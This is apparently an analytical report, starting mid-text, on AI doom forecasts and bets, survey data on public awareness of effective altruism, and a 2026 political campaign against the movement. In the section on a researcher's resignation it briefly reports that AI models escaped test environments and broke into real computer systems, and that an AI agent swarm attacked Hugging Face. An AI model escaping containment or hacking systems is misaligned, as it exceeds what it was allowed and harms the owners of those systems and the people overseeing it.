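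So far the project's forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Hubinger gives a much higher probability for a far worse event, but Alexander says this kind of forecaster has underestimated AI.

### What a p(doom) is good for

Harford also says that many predictions are small talk, that others are bids for attention or reputation, and that even an accurate one may be useless for a decision. He gives the example of a mainframe manufacturer that forecast the world's demand for computing power without considering whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the true p(doom) would still have to find out which systems were dangerous and what would make them safer.

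But the probability of doom does affect how much a government should give up for a safety rule. Officials who refuse to estimate it still have to decide whether to adopt the rule, so they make a rough judgment privately. A sensible compromise is to test the rule against a wide range of estimates. If it is worth adopting even at a 1% risk, officials don't need to settle the argument between Pinker and Alexander first.

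Averaging many people's estimates would not settle the question either. Shendruk says that combining baseless numbers produces "a single baseless number". That goes a little too far, since averaging cancels errors that point in different directions. But it can't cancel an error that everyone shares.

### Betting on the end of the world

Effective altruists and rationalists often treat a bet as a test of sincerity. Someone who claims to be 90% sure but won't risk $10 at even odds probably isn't 90% sure. Alexander's offer to put money on a debate comes from this tradition, as do the challenges economists such as Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan have made to people who predict doom.

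Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after winning, so they have to be paid in advance. In 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Such a bet works as a gesture but is a poor measure of belief, because it is really a loan.

Suppose a sceptic hands over $100 now and gets $200 back in ten years if people are still alive, which amounts to interest of 7.2% a year. A bank charging 5% would be owed only $163 after ten years, and it couldn't collect after an extinction either. Even someone certain of doom should therefore borrow from the bank before taking the sceptic's bet.

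A lower estimate of the risk is even harder to detect. Someone who would normally pay at most 5% interest, but who sees a 10% chance of extinction within the decade, would be willing to owe up to $181 (163 ÷ 0.9), which is about 6.1% a year. Ordinary differences in how badly people need cash could easily hide that change of roughly one percentage point. Each side also has to trust the other to pay, and money is of little use to someone who expects to die soon after receiving it.

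Many outsiders find betting on disasters crass, because the bettor seems to gain from other people's deaths. In 2003 the US Defense Department cancelled a planned market on events in the Middle East one day after two senators denounced it as gambling on terrorism. Rationalists think a stake only makes the forecaster more careful, and they offer bets to show that they are serious. But an offer to bet on human extinction can suggest to someone unfamiliar with the custom that the person doesn't take extinction seriously.

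Pinker's suggestion that people bet on verifiable predictions avoids most of this. He and Alexander could name a task that no AI can yet do and bet on whether an AI will do it by the end of 2028. But such a bet would test their views of AI's abilities, and the tournament's follow-up study found that even its best short-term questions would barely narrow the disagreement about catastrophe.

### Looking for sincerity elsewhere

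People who distrust p(doom) often suspect that it is a sales pitch. Some readers took Hubinger's post for fear marketing because Anthropic was weeks from selling its shares to the public. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander answers that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that academics with nothing to sell are just as worried. Shendruk thinks talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as fraud and blackmail with faked images.

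The first of those points is strong evidence of sincerity, since nobody could have been advertising a product that didn't exist. The survey of researchers is weaker evidence. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the EA Forum, warns that a researcher who gives a probability in a survey may never treat extinction as a real possibility when making decisions.

A financial stake in AI doesn't show whether a person's warnings about it are sincere or true. Jaan Tallinn, who owns a stake in Anthropic that may be worth billions of dollars, told people at the United Nations in September that he was "completely terrified" of where the industry was going. He says he invests because he fears that AI will kill everyone. Mathur is inclined to believe him but thinks Tallinn's allies may also want a say in how governments regulate the industry.

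Outsiders also look at how people who worry about extinction live. The Irish Times column asks whether it is still worth paying into a pension. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance within the decade can reasonably answer yes, because that leaves a 90% chance that they will need the money.

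## What surveys say Americans know and think of effective altruism

In early 2025 about 12% of US adults said they had heard of effective altruism, but probably only 1% to 2% really had. Most of those who hadn't heard of it liked the idea after reading a short description. These figures all come from before the Trump administration began attacking the movement by name in 2026.

The results here come from Pulse, a repeated survey of US adults by Rethink Priorities. *Pulse 2024* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) covers the first wave, which 4,890 people answered between July and September 2024. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Elsey and Moss, 2025) covers the second, which about 5,600 people answered between February and April 2025. The researchers adjusted the results to match the adult population on age, sex, income, race, education, region and party.

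### Claimed awareness and real awareness

Participants first saw a list of terms and picked the ones they had heard of. Those who picked "effective altruism" then said whether they had at least a basic understanding of it, and those who said yes had to explain it. The researchers marked each explanation against a stringent standard and a permissive one. An explanation met the stringent standard if it referred clearly to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through donations or a career, or to a person or scandal linked to the movement. A vaguer answer that hinted at the core ideas met only the permissive standard. Definitions copied from the internet didn't count.

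The list also included "globally neutral advocacy", a term Rethink Priorities had invented. In both waves, about 8% of adults claimed to have heard of it, presumably because they knew the separate words. Fewer adults, 5%, claimed to have heard of longtermism.

Subtracting the 8% from the 12% may not give an accurate estimate of how many adults know of effective altruism (it would give 4%), because people falsely claim to recognize some phrases more often than others. They may do so more often with "effective altruism" because it combines two familiar words with pleasant associations. Asking people to explain the term avoids this problem, though it may miss those who have heard of the movement but can't describe it.

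Rethink Priorities had used similar checks before. The table also includes results from *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, which reports on a survey of 6,130 people, and *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, which reports on a later survey.

| Survey | Claimed to have heard of EA | Met the permissive standard | Met the stringent standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
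| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| July to September 2024 | 12% | 1% to 2% | Less than 1% |
| February to April 2025 | 12% | 1% to 2% | About 1% or less |

Awareness seems to have fallen over these three years, but Rethink Priorities concludes only that it did not reliably rise after FTX collapsed in November 2022. When so few people know a term, judging answers slightly more strictly can change the result a lot. The 2022 researchers suspected that even their stringent figure was too high.

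A commenter on the 2022 results thought the estimate of how many Americans met the stringent standard was far too high, and guessed that only 0.1% could meet it. One of the researchers replied that this would mean only about 50 people met the standard for every American at least moderately engaged in the movement. He thought many more people than that must hear of effective altruism and never get involved.

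Polls without such checks can be badly misleading. In 2023 the polling company YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism, and that 81% of those people approved of it. If real awareness was about 3%, as Rethink Priorities found that October using its permissive standard, at least six in seven of those who claimed familiarity probably didn't know the movement. Most of the approval would then have come from people reacting to just the name.

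### Who has heard of it

Awareness was highest among people with more education, people with higher incomes and people aged about 25 to 45. In 2025, men were two to three times as likely as women to know of effective altruism. Graduates of some top-ranked universities were more likely to know of it than other graduates. Rethink Priorities' separate work at elite American universities suggests that awareness there may average more than 10%. So an effective altruist who studied at one of these universities and works in technology could easily overestimate how well known the movement is.

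The movement's leading thinkers are obscure too. About 1% to 2% of adults claimed to have heard of William MacAskill or Nick Bostrom, about the same share as for Jim Spacer, a name the researchers made up. The table shows how many people claimed to recognise some other names in 2025.

| Name | Claimed to have heard of it |
|---|---|
| Doctors Without Borders | 63% |
| OpenAI | 62% |
| Gates Foundation | 59% |
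| Sam Bankman-Fried | 20% |
| FTX | 16% |
| GiveWell | 6% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4% |
| 80,000 Hours | About 1% |

Some of these claims are probably mistaken too. In the first wave, the animal charity The Humane League appeared to be the best-known organisation in the movement, but readers suspected that respondents had confused it with the Humane Society, whose name many local animal shelters share, or with the pop group The Human League.

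More people had heard of Bankman-Fried than claimed to have heard of effective altruism. Between the two survey waves, recognition of him fell by two percentage points and recognition of FTX fell by three.

### What people who know the movement think of it

Among people who really knew of effective altruism in 2025, 65% to 70% felt positive about it and 20% to 28% felt negative, depending on how strictly awareness was defined. These percentages are rough because few people qualified. In the first wave, only 39 participants met the stringent standard, and another 34 met only the permissive one. With 39 people, a result near 50% could easily be off by 16 points in either direction by chance.

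One reader of the first wave wondered whether people liked the movement less as they learned more about it. Of those who met the stringent standard, 51% were positive and 38% negative. Of everyone who met the permissive standard, including the stringent group, 70% were positive and 22% negative.

But the stringent standard measures how sure the researchers were that someone had encountered the movement. A person could meet that standard by mentioning the movement's link to FTX, even while misunderstanding most of what effective altruists believe. Nine participants mentioned the link, and all nine felt negative about effective altruism. If the 38% applies directly to the 39 people, about 15 of them were negative, and without those nine the share falls to about 6 in 30, or 20%. The apparent effect of knowing more could therefore come mostly from having heard about the fraud.

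In the second wave, people who had heard of FTX also rated effective altruism lower than people who had not. Among those who met the stringent standard, the average ratings were 4.4 and 5.6. Under the permissive standard, they were 4.5 and 5.5. The scandal probably explains some of this gap, but people who had heard of FTX may also differ in other ways, such as how closely they follow business news.

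### What everyone else thinks of the idea

At the end of the survey, people who had not heard of effective altruism read a short text in which it was described as a philosophy and a community whose members use reasoning and evidence to find the best ways of doing good, for example by comparing how much charities achieve per dollar. The text then listed three causes the movement supports: global poverty, factory farming, and risks to the long-term future such as AI.

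In 2025, 57% of these people felt positive about what they read, 36% were neutral and 7% felt negative. The table compares the two waves.

| Group | Positive in 2024 | Positive in 2025 | Negative in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who had not heard of EA | 64% | 57% | 7% |
| Democrats | 73% | 67% | 4% |
| Republicans | 59% | 50% | 10% |

As positive answers fell, negative answers also fell, from 9% to 7%, and more people were neutral. The drop in positive answers was largest among Republicans, older people and people with less education. The gap between the parties widened from 14 points to 17, although half of Republicans still liked the idea and only one in ten disliked it.

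The parties' different views of the movement's causes may explain some of this gap. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, the full report on the first wave, found that Republicans rated global health and the welfare of farmed animals noticeably lower than Democrats did, but rated the risks of AI about the same. Republicans who disliked the description may therefore have been objecting to foreign aid or animal welfare rather than to the use of evidence. The second wave took place while the new Trump administration was cutting foreign aid, which could also have made a description that mentions global poverty sound more partisan. Rethink Priorities did not test either explanation.

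Before 2026, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in awareness of effective altruism was also shrinking. In 2022, 7.2% of Democrats and 4.3% of Republicans met the permissive standard. The gap was slight in 2024 and smaller in 2025.

### Liking the idea and acting on it

The description mentioned evidence and cost-effectiveness, but not credences, scored predictions, bets or expected value. So the surveys show what people think of the idea of effective altruism, but very little about their views of its reasoning habits. Someone could like the description and still find an estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction absurd. The laboratory studies, in which people accepted advisers' odds but thought less of donors who calculated, test reactions to these habits more directly.

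The description is also easy to like, since few people would object to charities that achieve more per dollar, and it did not ask anyone to stop giving to a favourite cause. Without a comparison, it is hard to tell whether 57% is high, because people might respond just as warmly to a short description of any group that wants to do good. One reader asked for favourability ratings of organisations such as the Gates Foundation, and Rethink Priorities thought it could collect them.

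Support was weaker when the survey asked about particular priorities. The first wave asked some participants how important ten causes were, and others whether they supported donations to those causes. Cancer research and mental health ranked highest on both questions. Rethink Priorities estimates that about 69% of adults would support donations to cancer research more strongly than donations to global health, and that about 75% would rate cancer research as more important than the welfare of farmed animals. Participants still rated almost every cause as important.

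Most people also disagreed that the majority of Americans could and should give 10% of their income to people in poor countries, which is close to the Giving What We Can pledge. Many probably underestimated how rich they were by global standards, so better information might change some minds. About 54% of adults had given to charity in the past year, but only 2% of donors reported using a recognised charity evaluator.

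AI may be the subject on which the public and the movement agree most. In the first wave, people were more likely to agree that AI could seriously endanger humanity, and so needs research, oversight or even a pause, than that companies should develop it as fast as possible. But they also supported giving more attention to present problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy, and 60% said they worried little about AI from day to day. They ranked AI risk in the bottom half of the ten causes, so people who want AI regulated may not think it deserves their donations.

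### A surveyor from inside the movement

Rethink Priorities is part of the movement it surveys, and organisations in the movement use its results to plan outreach. David Moss, one of the researchers, recalled in comments on the first wave that some members had wondered after FTX whether the name "effective altruism" had become too toxic to keep. The second report points out that women, Black Americans and Hispanic Americans liked the description more than average but were less likely to know of the movement, and suggests that reaching them could be especially valuable.

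Rethink Priorities challenged YouGov's figure of 22% as too high, although an organisation with these interests might be expected to exaggerate the movement's fame and popularity. Its awareness estimates are also more credible because it published how it marked the answers. The surveyor's position matters more for the description of effective altruism given to respondents, because its writer can make the movement sound more or less appealing. A critic might have mentioned Bankman-Fried, or that the movement's largest grantmaker now spends most of its money on long-term risks. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that different wording could produce different answers.

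### Polls since September 2026

Rethink Priorities does not appear to have published a third wave of Pulse, and no comparable figures from after September 2026 were found. On 20 October Singer cited The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with effective altruism's ideas support it. He gave no percentage, pollster or date. YouGov regularly polls Americans for the magazine, so the claim may be based on a YouGov poll.

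Even if the claim is correct, it may not be new. "Familiar" could describe people who say they have heard of the movement, people who can explain it, or people who have just read a description, and earlier surveys found majority support in all three groups. Singer contrasts this support with President Trump's approval rating, which he gives as −26%, but nearly every American knows Trump, so his rating covers the whole public. Singer also cites a poll in which more than two thirds of Americans were concerned about how fast AI is developing, which is evidence that they agree with the movement on AI, but not that they support it.

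It is therefore unknown whether the political attacks have made effective altruism better known or more partisan. Republicans could have changed their minds, since about 40% of those who read the description in 2025 were neutral, and people without a firm view may follow their party's leaders.

If Rethink Priorities repeated its survey with the same questions, the results would be hard to interpret. Suppose that 1.5% of adults know of the movement and a quarter of them dislike it. If another 3% then learn of it from politicians' attacks, and 60% of these newcomers dislike it, the share of negative views among people who know of the movement would rise from 25% to 48% without anyone changing their mind. Answers to the description of effective altruism could also mislead, because only people who have not heard of the movement read it, which would exclude anyone who learned of it from the attacks.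 To measure the change, Rethink Priorities would have to show everyone the description or resurvey the people from its 2025 survey.

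## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism in 2026

In September 2026, members of the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name, just as the heads of several AI companies were asking for slower development. In 2025, Rethink Priorities found that only 1% to 2% of American adults really knew of the movement, so many people probably first heard of it from its opponents.

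### Accusations older than the campaign

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, had been making the case against effective altruism for years. In November 2025 he wrote on X that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires, with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz. He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a moratorium on advanced AI and traces much of their money to a few donors. Few people dispute that the funding is concentrated, but this doesn't show that the donors created the distrust, since people can worry about their jobs and privacy without reading anything a donor paid for.

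The Pentagon joined the campaign in early 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its AI without restrictions. Futrelle (2026) reports in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the company's outlook as "defective altruism". Forlini also quotes Hegseth, without a date, accusing effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission. That remark probably belongs to the same dispute, because it concerns who controls military AI, not extinction.

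Trump's own supporters disagreed about AI rules. In May more than 60 of them, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter from a group called Humans First, which asked the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had a part in the group's origins, so some Trump allies suspected "astroturf", a rich donors' campaign disguised as a grassroots one. Sacks attacked Humans First on the same grounds. A conservative effective altruist who belongs to the group complained about this on the EA Forum, in *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*

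### From a resignation to a slogan

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), the companies had already caused alarm that summer by announcing that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into real computer systems. Evan Hubinger's public reply made things worse for Anthropic. He agreed with Coxon, said that the company had no plan yet, and gave his estimate of the chance of extinction (Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

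Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon gave up his shares to leave Anthropic. The company was about to sell shares to the public, so the decision was expensive, which makes it better evidence of his sincerity than anything he wrote.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents, like the one that had attacked the company Hugging Face in July, might be able to take over the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also supported a slowdown. Share prices fell when markets opened on Monday (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)).

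Trump answered that day, 14 September, with six posts on his social network. He called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, comparing it to climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia, and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) also quotes him calling AI's opponents "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accusing Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel".

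By the next day, a Defense Department account had posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, repeated the attack on Fox News. On 17 September, Gold reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Two days later, Trump promised not to hinder the AI industry in any way and announced an "AI Force", but did not make clear what it would be.

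A memo attacking effective altruism began to circulate in the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and described it on 24 September in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. In the conservative press, the New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". On 29 October the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleged a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated AI slowdown (Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*).

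### Who spoke for the government

Later accounts often ran these statements together. The table separates them by the speaker's position.

| Speaker | Position | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | President | There is a "SICK conspiracy" against AI, and only China is happy about it |
| Defense Department research office | Official account on X | "Americanism, not effective altruism" |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defense | The ideology behind AI safety is "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian" |
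| Pete Hegseth | Defense secretary | "Defective altruism" (early 2026) |
| David Sacks | Trump adviser, formerly his AI "czar" | Groups linked to EA form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" |
| Author of the memo | Political adviser to Trump, not employed by the White House | Effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" |
| Unnamed senior official | White House | Amodei is "a little too weird" to meet Trump |

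In the September posts that news agencies quoted, Trump attacked AI safety and Amodei but did not name effective altruism. The subtitle of Futrelle's article nevertheless describes the president as decrying the movement, and some of its members complained of direct attacks by him. As people repeated the story, they also made the memo sound more official. eNCA, which carried a report by the news agency AFP in November, called it a White House memo, though its author worked elsewhere.

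The slogan came from the research office's account. Michael, who runs that office, made the same argument on television, so it is fair to call this part of the campaign official, whoever wrote the post. One forum member played down the slogan because it did not come from Hegseth.

### The target: loyalty, money or arithmetic

Most of the attacks were about loyalty. The word "Americanism" implies that effective altruists are un-American, and a source close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that Amodei embodied a "globalist approach" at odds with America First. The memo says the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and possible machine minds over Americans.

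Each pair in the memo contrasts someone distant with someone close. In Everett and colleagues' experiments, people thought a grandmother was disloyal for putting strangers before her grandson. The memo describes a movement that would similarly put strangers before the whole country.

The memo's comment about shrimp is the closest the campaign came to addressing the movement's reasoning, but it attacked the conclusion and left out the steps behind it. Suppose a donor thinks a shrimp's pain matters a thousandth as much as a person's, and can spare either one person or 100,000 shrimp from similar pain for the same price. The calculation favours the shrimp by 100 to 1 (100,000 × 0.001). But nobody knows how to check the guess of a thousandth, and if the right figure were one in ten million, the calculation would favour the person by 100 to 1. A critic of expected-value reasoning could raise a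 serious objection by asking where such a figure comes from, but the memo reports only that some people prefer shrimp.

None of the quoted officials mentions calibration, scored predictions or bets. Calling the danger a hoax also avoids arguing about probabilities, because it accuses the people who state them of lying. On 14 September, Trump told an audience of technology executives by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over." That amounts to a forecast of 0%, and he gave no evidence for it.

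Money and elitism were also common themes. Basu (2026) writes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump found a familiar opponent in AI safety, an elite class of experts telling him no. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that September's warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI. Sacks has long argued that companies such as Anthropic talk about safety because they want rules that hurt their competitors. Trump, however, asked why any industry's leaders would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules are unlikely to both bankrupt Anthropic and protect it from competition. If Trump is right about the cost, the companies' support for regulation looks more sincere.

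Wang's charge of coordination partly describes ordinary politics. Effective altruists pay for research, advocacy and political action committees, and they hope to change the law, as the AI companies' lobbyists do. Voters have good reason to want to know who is paying. But a well-organised campaign can still be right, and it is hard to attribute Coxon's resignation to a donor.

The administration's best argument is that China might overtake American companies if they alone slowed down, and Altman himself wrote that pacing would need international coordination. This argument has little to do with effective altruism, and someone could accept it while admiring the movement. Altman and Musk backed a slowdown, and Bannon wanted the government to approve new models. The slogan made it easier to treat a policy with such varied supporters as the belief of one strange group. Forlini and Beatrice Nolan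 similarly conclude that opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit a much wider anxiety before it leads to legislation.

If so, there is little sign that it worked on the public. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll from around that time in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. They write that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, although the hacks and the companies' own warnings could easily explain that.

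### Critics who also opposed Trump

Many left-wing writers ridiculed the campaign without defending effective altruism. In The Nation, Futrelle treats Sacks's theory as a product of the paranoid right, but the article's subtitle calls the movement's excesses "far worse" than its talk of doom. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, jokes that the administration is hostile to both effectiveness and altruism. According to the article's subtitle, Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Gyauch-Lewis also says the Pentagon's seemingly unprompted post started the conflict, but this overlooks Hegseth's earlier attack and Sacks's years of complaints.

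Left-wing writers agree with the administration that effective altruism is a rich people's movement with bizarre ideas and too much influence over AI, but they disagree about whom it serves. Conservatives say billionaires fund alarm about AI so that global institutions can take control of the technology, while the left-wing writers say the movement gives billionaires an excuse to get richer.

The philosopher Émile Torres has made the most detailed left-wing case against effective altruism. In 2019, a colleague at an existential risk centre in Cambridge told Torres that the movement was "the devil". Torres strongly disagreed, but changed sides within months. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls the movement "a dangerous cult" and mainly accuses it of hypocrisy. Torres cites, for example, an $18.5 million estate in Oxfordshire that the charity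 Effective Ventures bought for conferences, and says that most members learned of the purchase only when Torres tweeted about it.

The estate is awkward for a movement that asks what each dollar achieves, and a conservative attacking elitism could use the same example. But Torres also makes a criticism that is missing from the memo, objecting to the advice that people may work for harmful companies if they give their pay to good causes. This criticism does concern a reasoning habit, because someone who judges a career only by its expected value can weigh the donations against the harm and may accept a job that most people would consider wrong.

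*We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* was published by Talking Points Memo, a liberal political site, and its writer admits to having no technical background. The writer thinks choosing charities by evidence is good advice that nearly everyone already accepts, but finds the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism absurd. Learning that Coxon had spent formative years among London's rationalists made the writer more doubtful about his warning. The writer still refuses to conclude that AI is safe just because these ideas seem absurd.

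That inference is more careful than the administration's. People's odd beliefs are a reason to trust their warnings less, but some of the evidence, such as the attack on Hugging Face, doesn't depend on their word.

Effective altruists face seemingly contradictory accusations that both start from something true. One forum member reported seeing them attacked on X as stooges of the Chinese Communist Party, while another found threads on Bluesky, a network popular with liberals, that accused them of serving Musk and big technology companies. Many effective altruists went to work for the leading AI companies, hoping to make the technology safer, and others fund groups that want to restrain those companies. Someone who notices only one of these facts will wrongly see the movement as simply serving the AI industry or simply opposing it.

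### Is Anthropic an effective altruist company?

The memo describes "The Anthropic knot" and names Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network. Torres, who is on the other side politically, writes that Anthropic is "basically an EA organization".

Both Amodeis reject the effective altruist label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he isn't a member of the movement. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the principles for Anthropic's AI, has said effective altruism is not a theme of the organisation.

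Anthropic does have ties to effective altruism. Scribner cites a Time investigation that found deep connections to the movement among the company's early staff and funders. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, who now works at Anthropic. According to AFP, people consider Dario Amodei a key figure in the movement's early days. Jaan Tallinn, who helped found the Cambridge centre, owns a large stake in the company.

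Much of this is compatible with the denials. Daniela Amodei was describing how she sees herself, and Time was describing where the company's people and money came from. Someone can leave a movement, or never join it, and still have married someone in it and hired from it. The denials would be misleading only if people took them to mean that the movement had hardly influenced the company.

Each side also has reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while the president's allies attacked it, and Curi and Caputo report that the company had been working to distance itself from the movement. The memo was meant to make Amodei the face of a fringe group. Calling him a founder exaggerates his role, since Ord and MacAskill started the movement.

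It is harder to tell whether effective altruist reasoning still guides what Anthropic does, and neither the memo nor the denials offer much evidence. A survey of current staff or an account of how the company made a difficult decision would help. Anthropic's behaviour doesn't fit the administration's picture very well. A company run by people who simply wanted to stop AI would not build some of the world's most capable models, and Coxon left because he thought Anthropic was racing. Money from the movement isn't decisive either. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, yet Altman met Trump during the Republican convention in September 2026, while Amodei became the campaign's villain.

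### Members argue about whether to answer

The conservative who had complained about Sacks returned to the EA Forum in September, called the campaign the movement's worst public relations crisis, and asked why its leaders seemed to be doing nothing. Others thought the FTX collapse was far worse because it involved a real crime. One member argued that effective altruists should keep doing good and let their reputation recover by itself, and another saw some dignity in ignoring the attacks. The Centre for Effective Altruism's media manager replied that the Centre was taking the matter seriously and working on it.

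Another member estimated that the Centre had spent $0.8 million to $0.9 million, about 4% of its 2025 budget, on marketing and communications, and wanted it to spend at least 10%. The Centre has said that it lacks suitable recruits, not money. From what this member had heard, it wanted people who were good at communication and also fully understood effective altruism. Both the member and the conservative thought it should accept professionals who knew less about the movement. Carla Zoe Cremer had made a similar complaint about hiring in 2020. The Centre's preference for insiders may have left the movement short of people who know how to communicate with outsiders.

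The argument also showed how partisan the movement might become. One member said Trump's political movement cares only about "real Americans" and is therefore the antithesis of everything effective altruism stands for. The conservative called this outrageously partisan and asked whether the member had ever talked at length with an intelligent Trump supporter. The member described his sources, including long conversations with his mother, admitted that they were of mixed quality and asked for better ones, "for the sake of steelmanning and fairness". The conservative recommended a book and some lectures. Few political arguments online go this way, and this one is a small example of members keeping to the community's reasoning habits in a heated dispute.

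Some members preferred to dispute the slogan. One had written a "Declaration of Effective Americanism", which the conservative signed, on the view that love of country and effective giving don't conflict. The conservative also feared, based on another member's guess, that some leaders secretly welcomed the attacks because being Trump's enemy could attract young left-wing recruits. Nobody produced evidence for this.

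### Public replies

Peter Singer's answer in October was openly political. He called the attacks bad faith and compared the lives saved by the movement's charities with the deaths that researchers attribute to the administration's cuts in foreign aid. He also repeated his argument that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond must save the child, even if it ruins a pair of shoes, and that distance makes no moral difference. This is the idea the memo attacks. A reader who believes Americans should come first will probably not accept it, because whether distance matters is the point in dispute.

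Singer says he is not an AI doomer, but he credits effective altruists with warning a decade ago that AI might not do what people want. The summer's hacks support that warning. But he describes a "misaligned" AI as one that wants to destroy humanity. The usual meaning is much broader, and nothing in the hacks showed an AI wanting that.

Abi Olvera, who discovered effective altruism while working as a diplomat in west Africa, thinks the public is judging the movement by its loudest minority (*Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, 2026). She lists work that rarely makes headlines, such as removing lead from paint and supporting bans on the pesticides most often used in suicides. In Sri Lanka, such bans cut suicides by about 70%. Most people she knows in AI safety work on limited problems such as cybersecurity or export controls, and many of them entered the field because of AI, with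 no interest in effective altruism.

The loud minority Olvera refers to are people who think AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone. She is probably right that they are a minority, but much lower estimates also alarm outsiders, so the movement would not sound reassuring even if typical members spoke in place of the loudest ones. Hubinger's estimate was only "more than 10%", and it caused much of the uproar in September.

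More seriously, she also believes, after many conversations, that more of these people privately see a smaller risk but "convey certainty to spur action". This is one person's impression, and she names nobody. If she is right, they have given up stating their probabilities honestly, the habit on which all the others depend, because a stated probability is useless to anyone else unless the speaker believes it.

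Singer tells the public that the movement asks a simple question about how to do the most good. In *3 thoughts on effective altruist comms*, Andy Masley (2026), who helped build the movement's network in Washington, argues that this message fails because critics object to a whole cluster of ideas about ethics, animals, minds and AI, rather than to the comparison of charities. He says these ideas look "completely insane" to anyone who sees only the conclusions, and he wants members to explain the reasoning as they would to a smart friend.

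He also wants them to promote the ideas without vouching for the people, just as someone can recommend markets without trusting everyone who calls himself a capitalist. This would free members to criticise one another and might reduce the insularity that Cremer described. The approach helps less with people who can't judge the arguments and have to decide whom to trust, as the writer at Talking Points Memo did.

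Leaders of the movement's organisations were friendlier when they spoke to reporters. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to sincerely misunderstand them, and that he saw the attention as a chance to explain them. He pointed to attendance at a conference in New York in mid-October as a sign of recovery. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, though it means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

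Robinson also said that global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years. In Jacobin, Jacob Davis reported that most of Coefficient Giving's grant money in 2025 went to long-term risks. Both can be right, because Davis counted one grantmaker in one year, while Robinson appears to mean the whole movement over a longer period, including the money that GiveWell directs.

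### What the name means to newcomers

Nobody has published a survey of people who learned of effective altruism from the campaign, and the other evidence is weak. A forum member found that the movement's Wikipedia page drew fewer readers than it had during OpenAI's boardroom dispute of 2023, and far fewer than during the FTX collapse. The conservative replied that angry users of X don't look things up before they post. Page views count only people curious enough to look, so they could stay low while millions of people formed an opinion from a slogan, but his figure of tens of millions was a guess.

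Newcomers' impressions of effective altruism probably depend on where they first encounter the name. On X, it may stand for disloyal people who want to hand AI to China, and on Bluesky for a billionaires' cult. The Economist gave its readers a much kinder introduction in October, when it put the movement on its cover as "this century's biggest idea". The hostile accounts treat effective altruism as mainly about AI, and rarely mention malaria nets or the movement's reasoning habits, such as scoring predictions.

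Officials and campaigners can now also use the name to dismiss a proposal without discussing it, as Trump's allies had already tried with Humans First. This gives anyone who works on AI safety a reason to avoid the name. One forum member wrote that the label had come to feel like a liability, and Olvera says many researchers don't even want to be called "AI safety".

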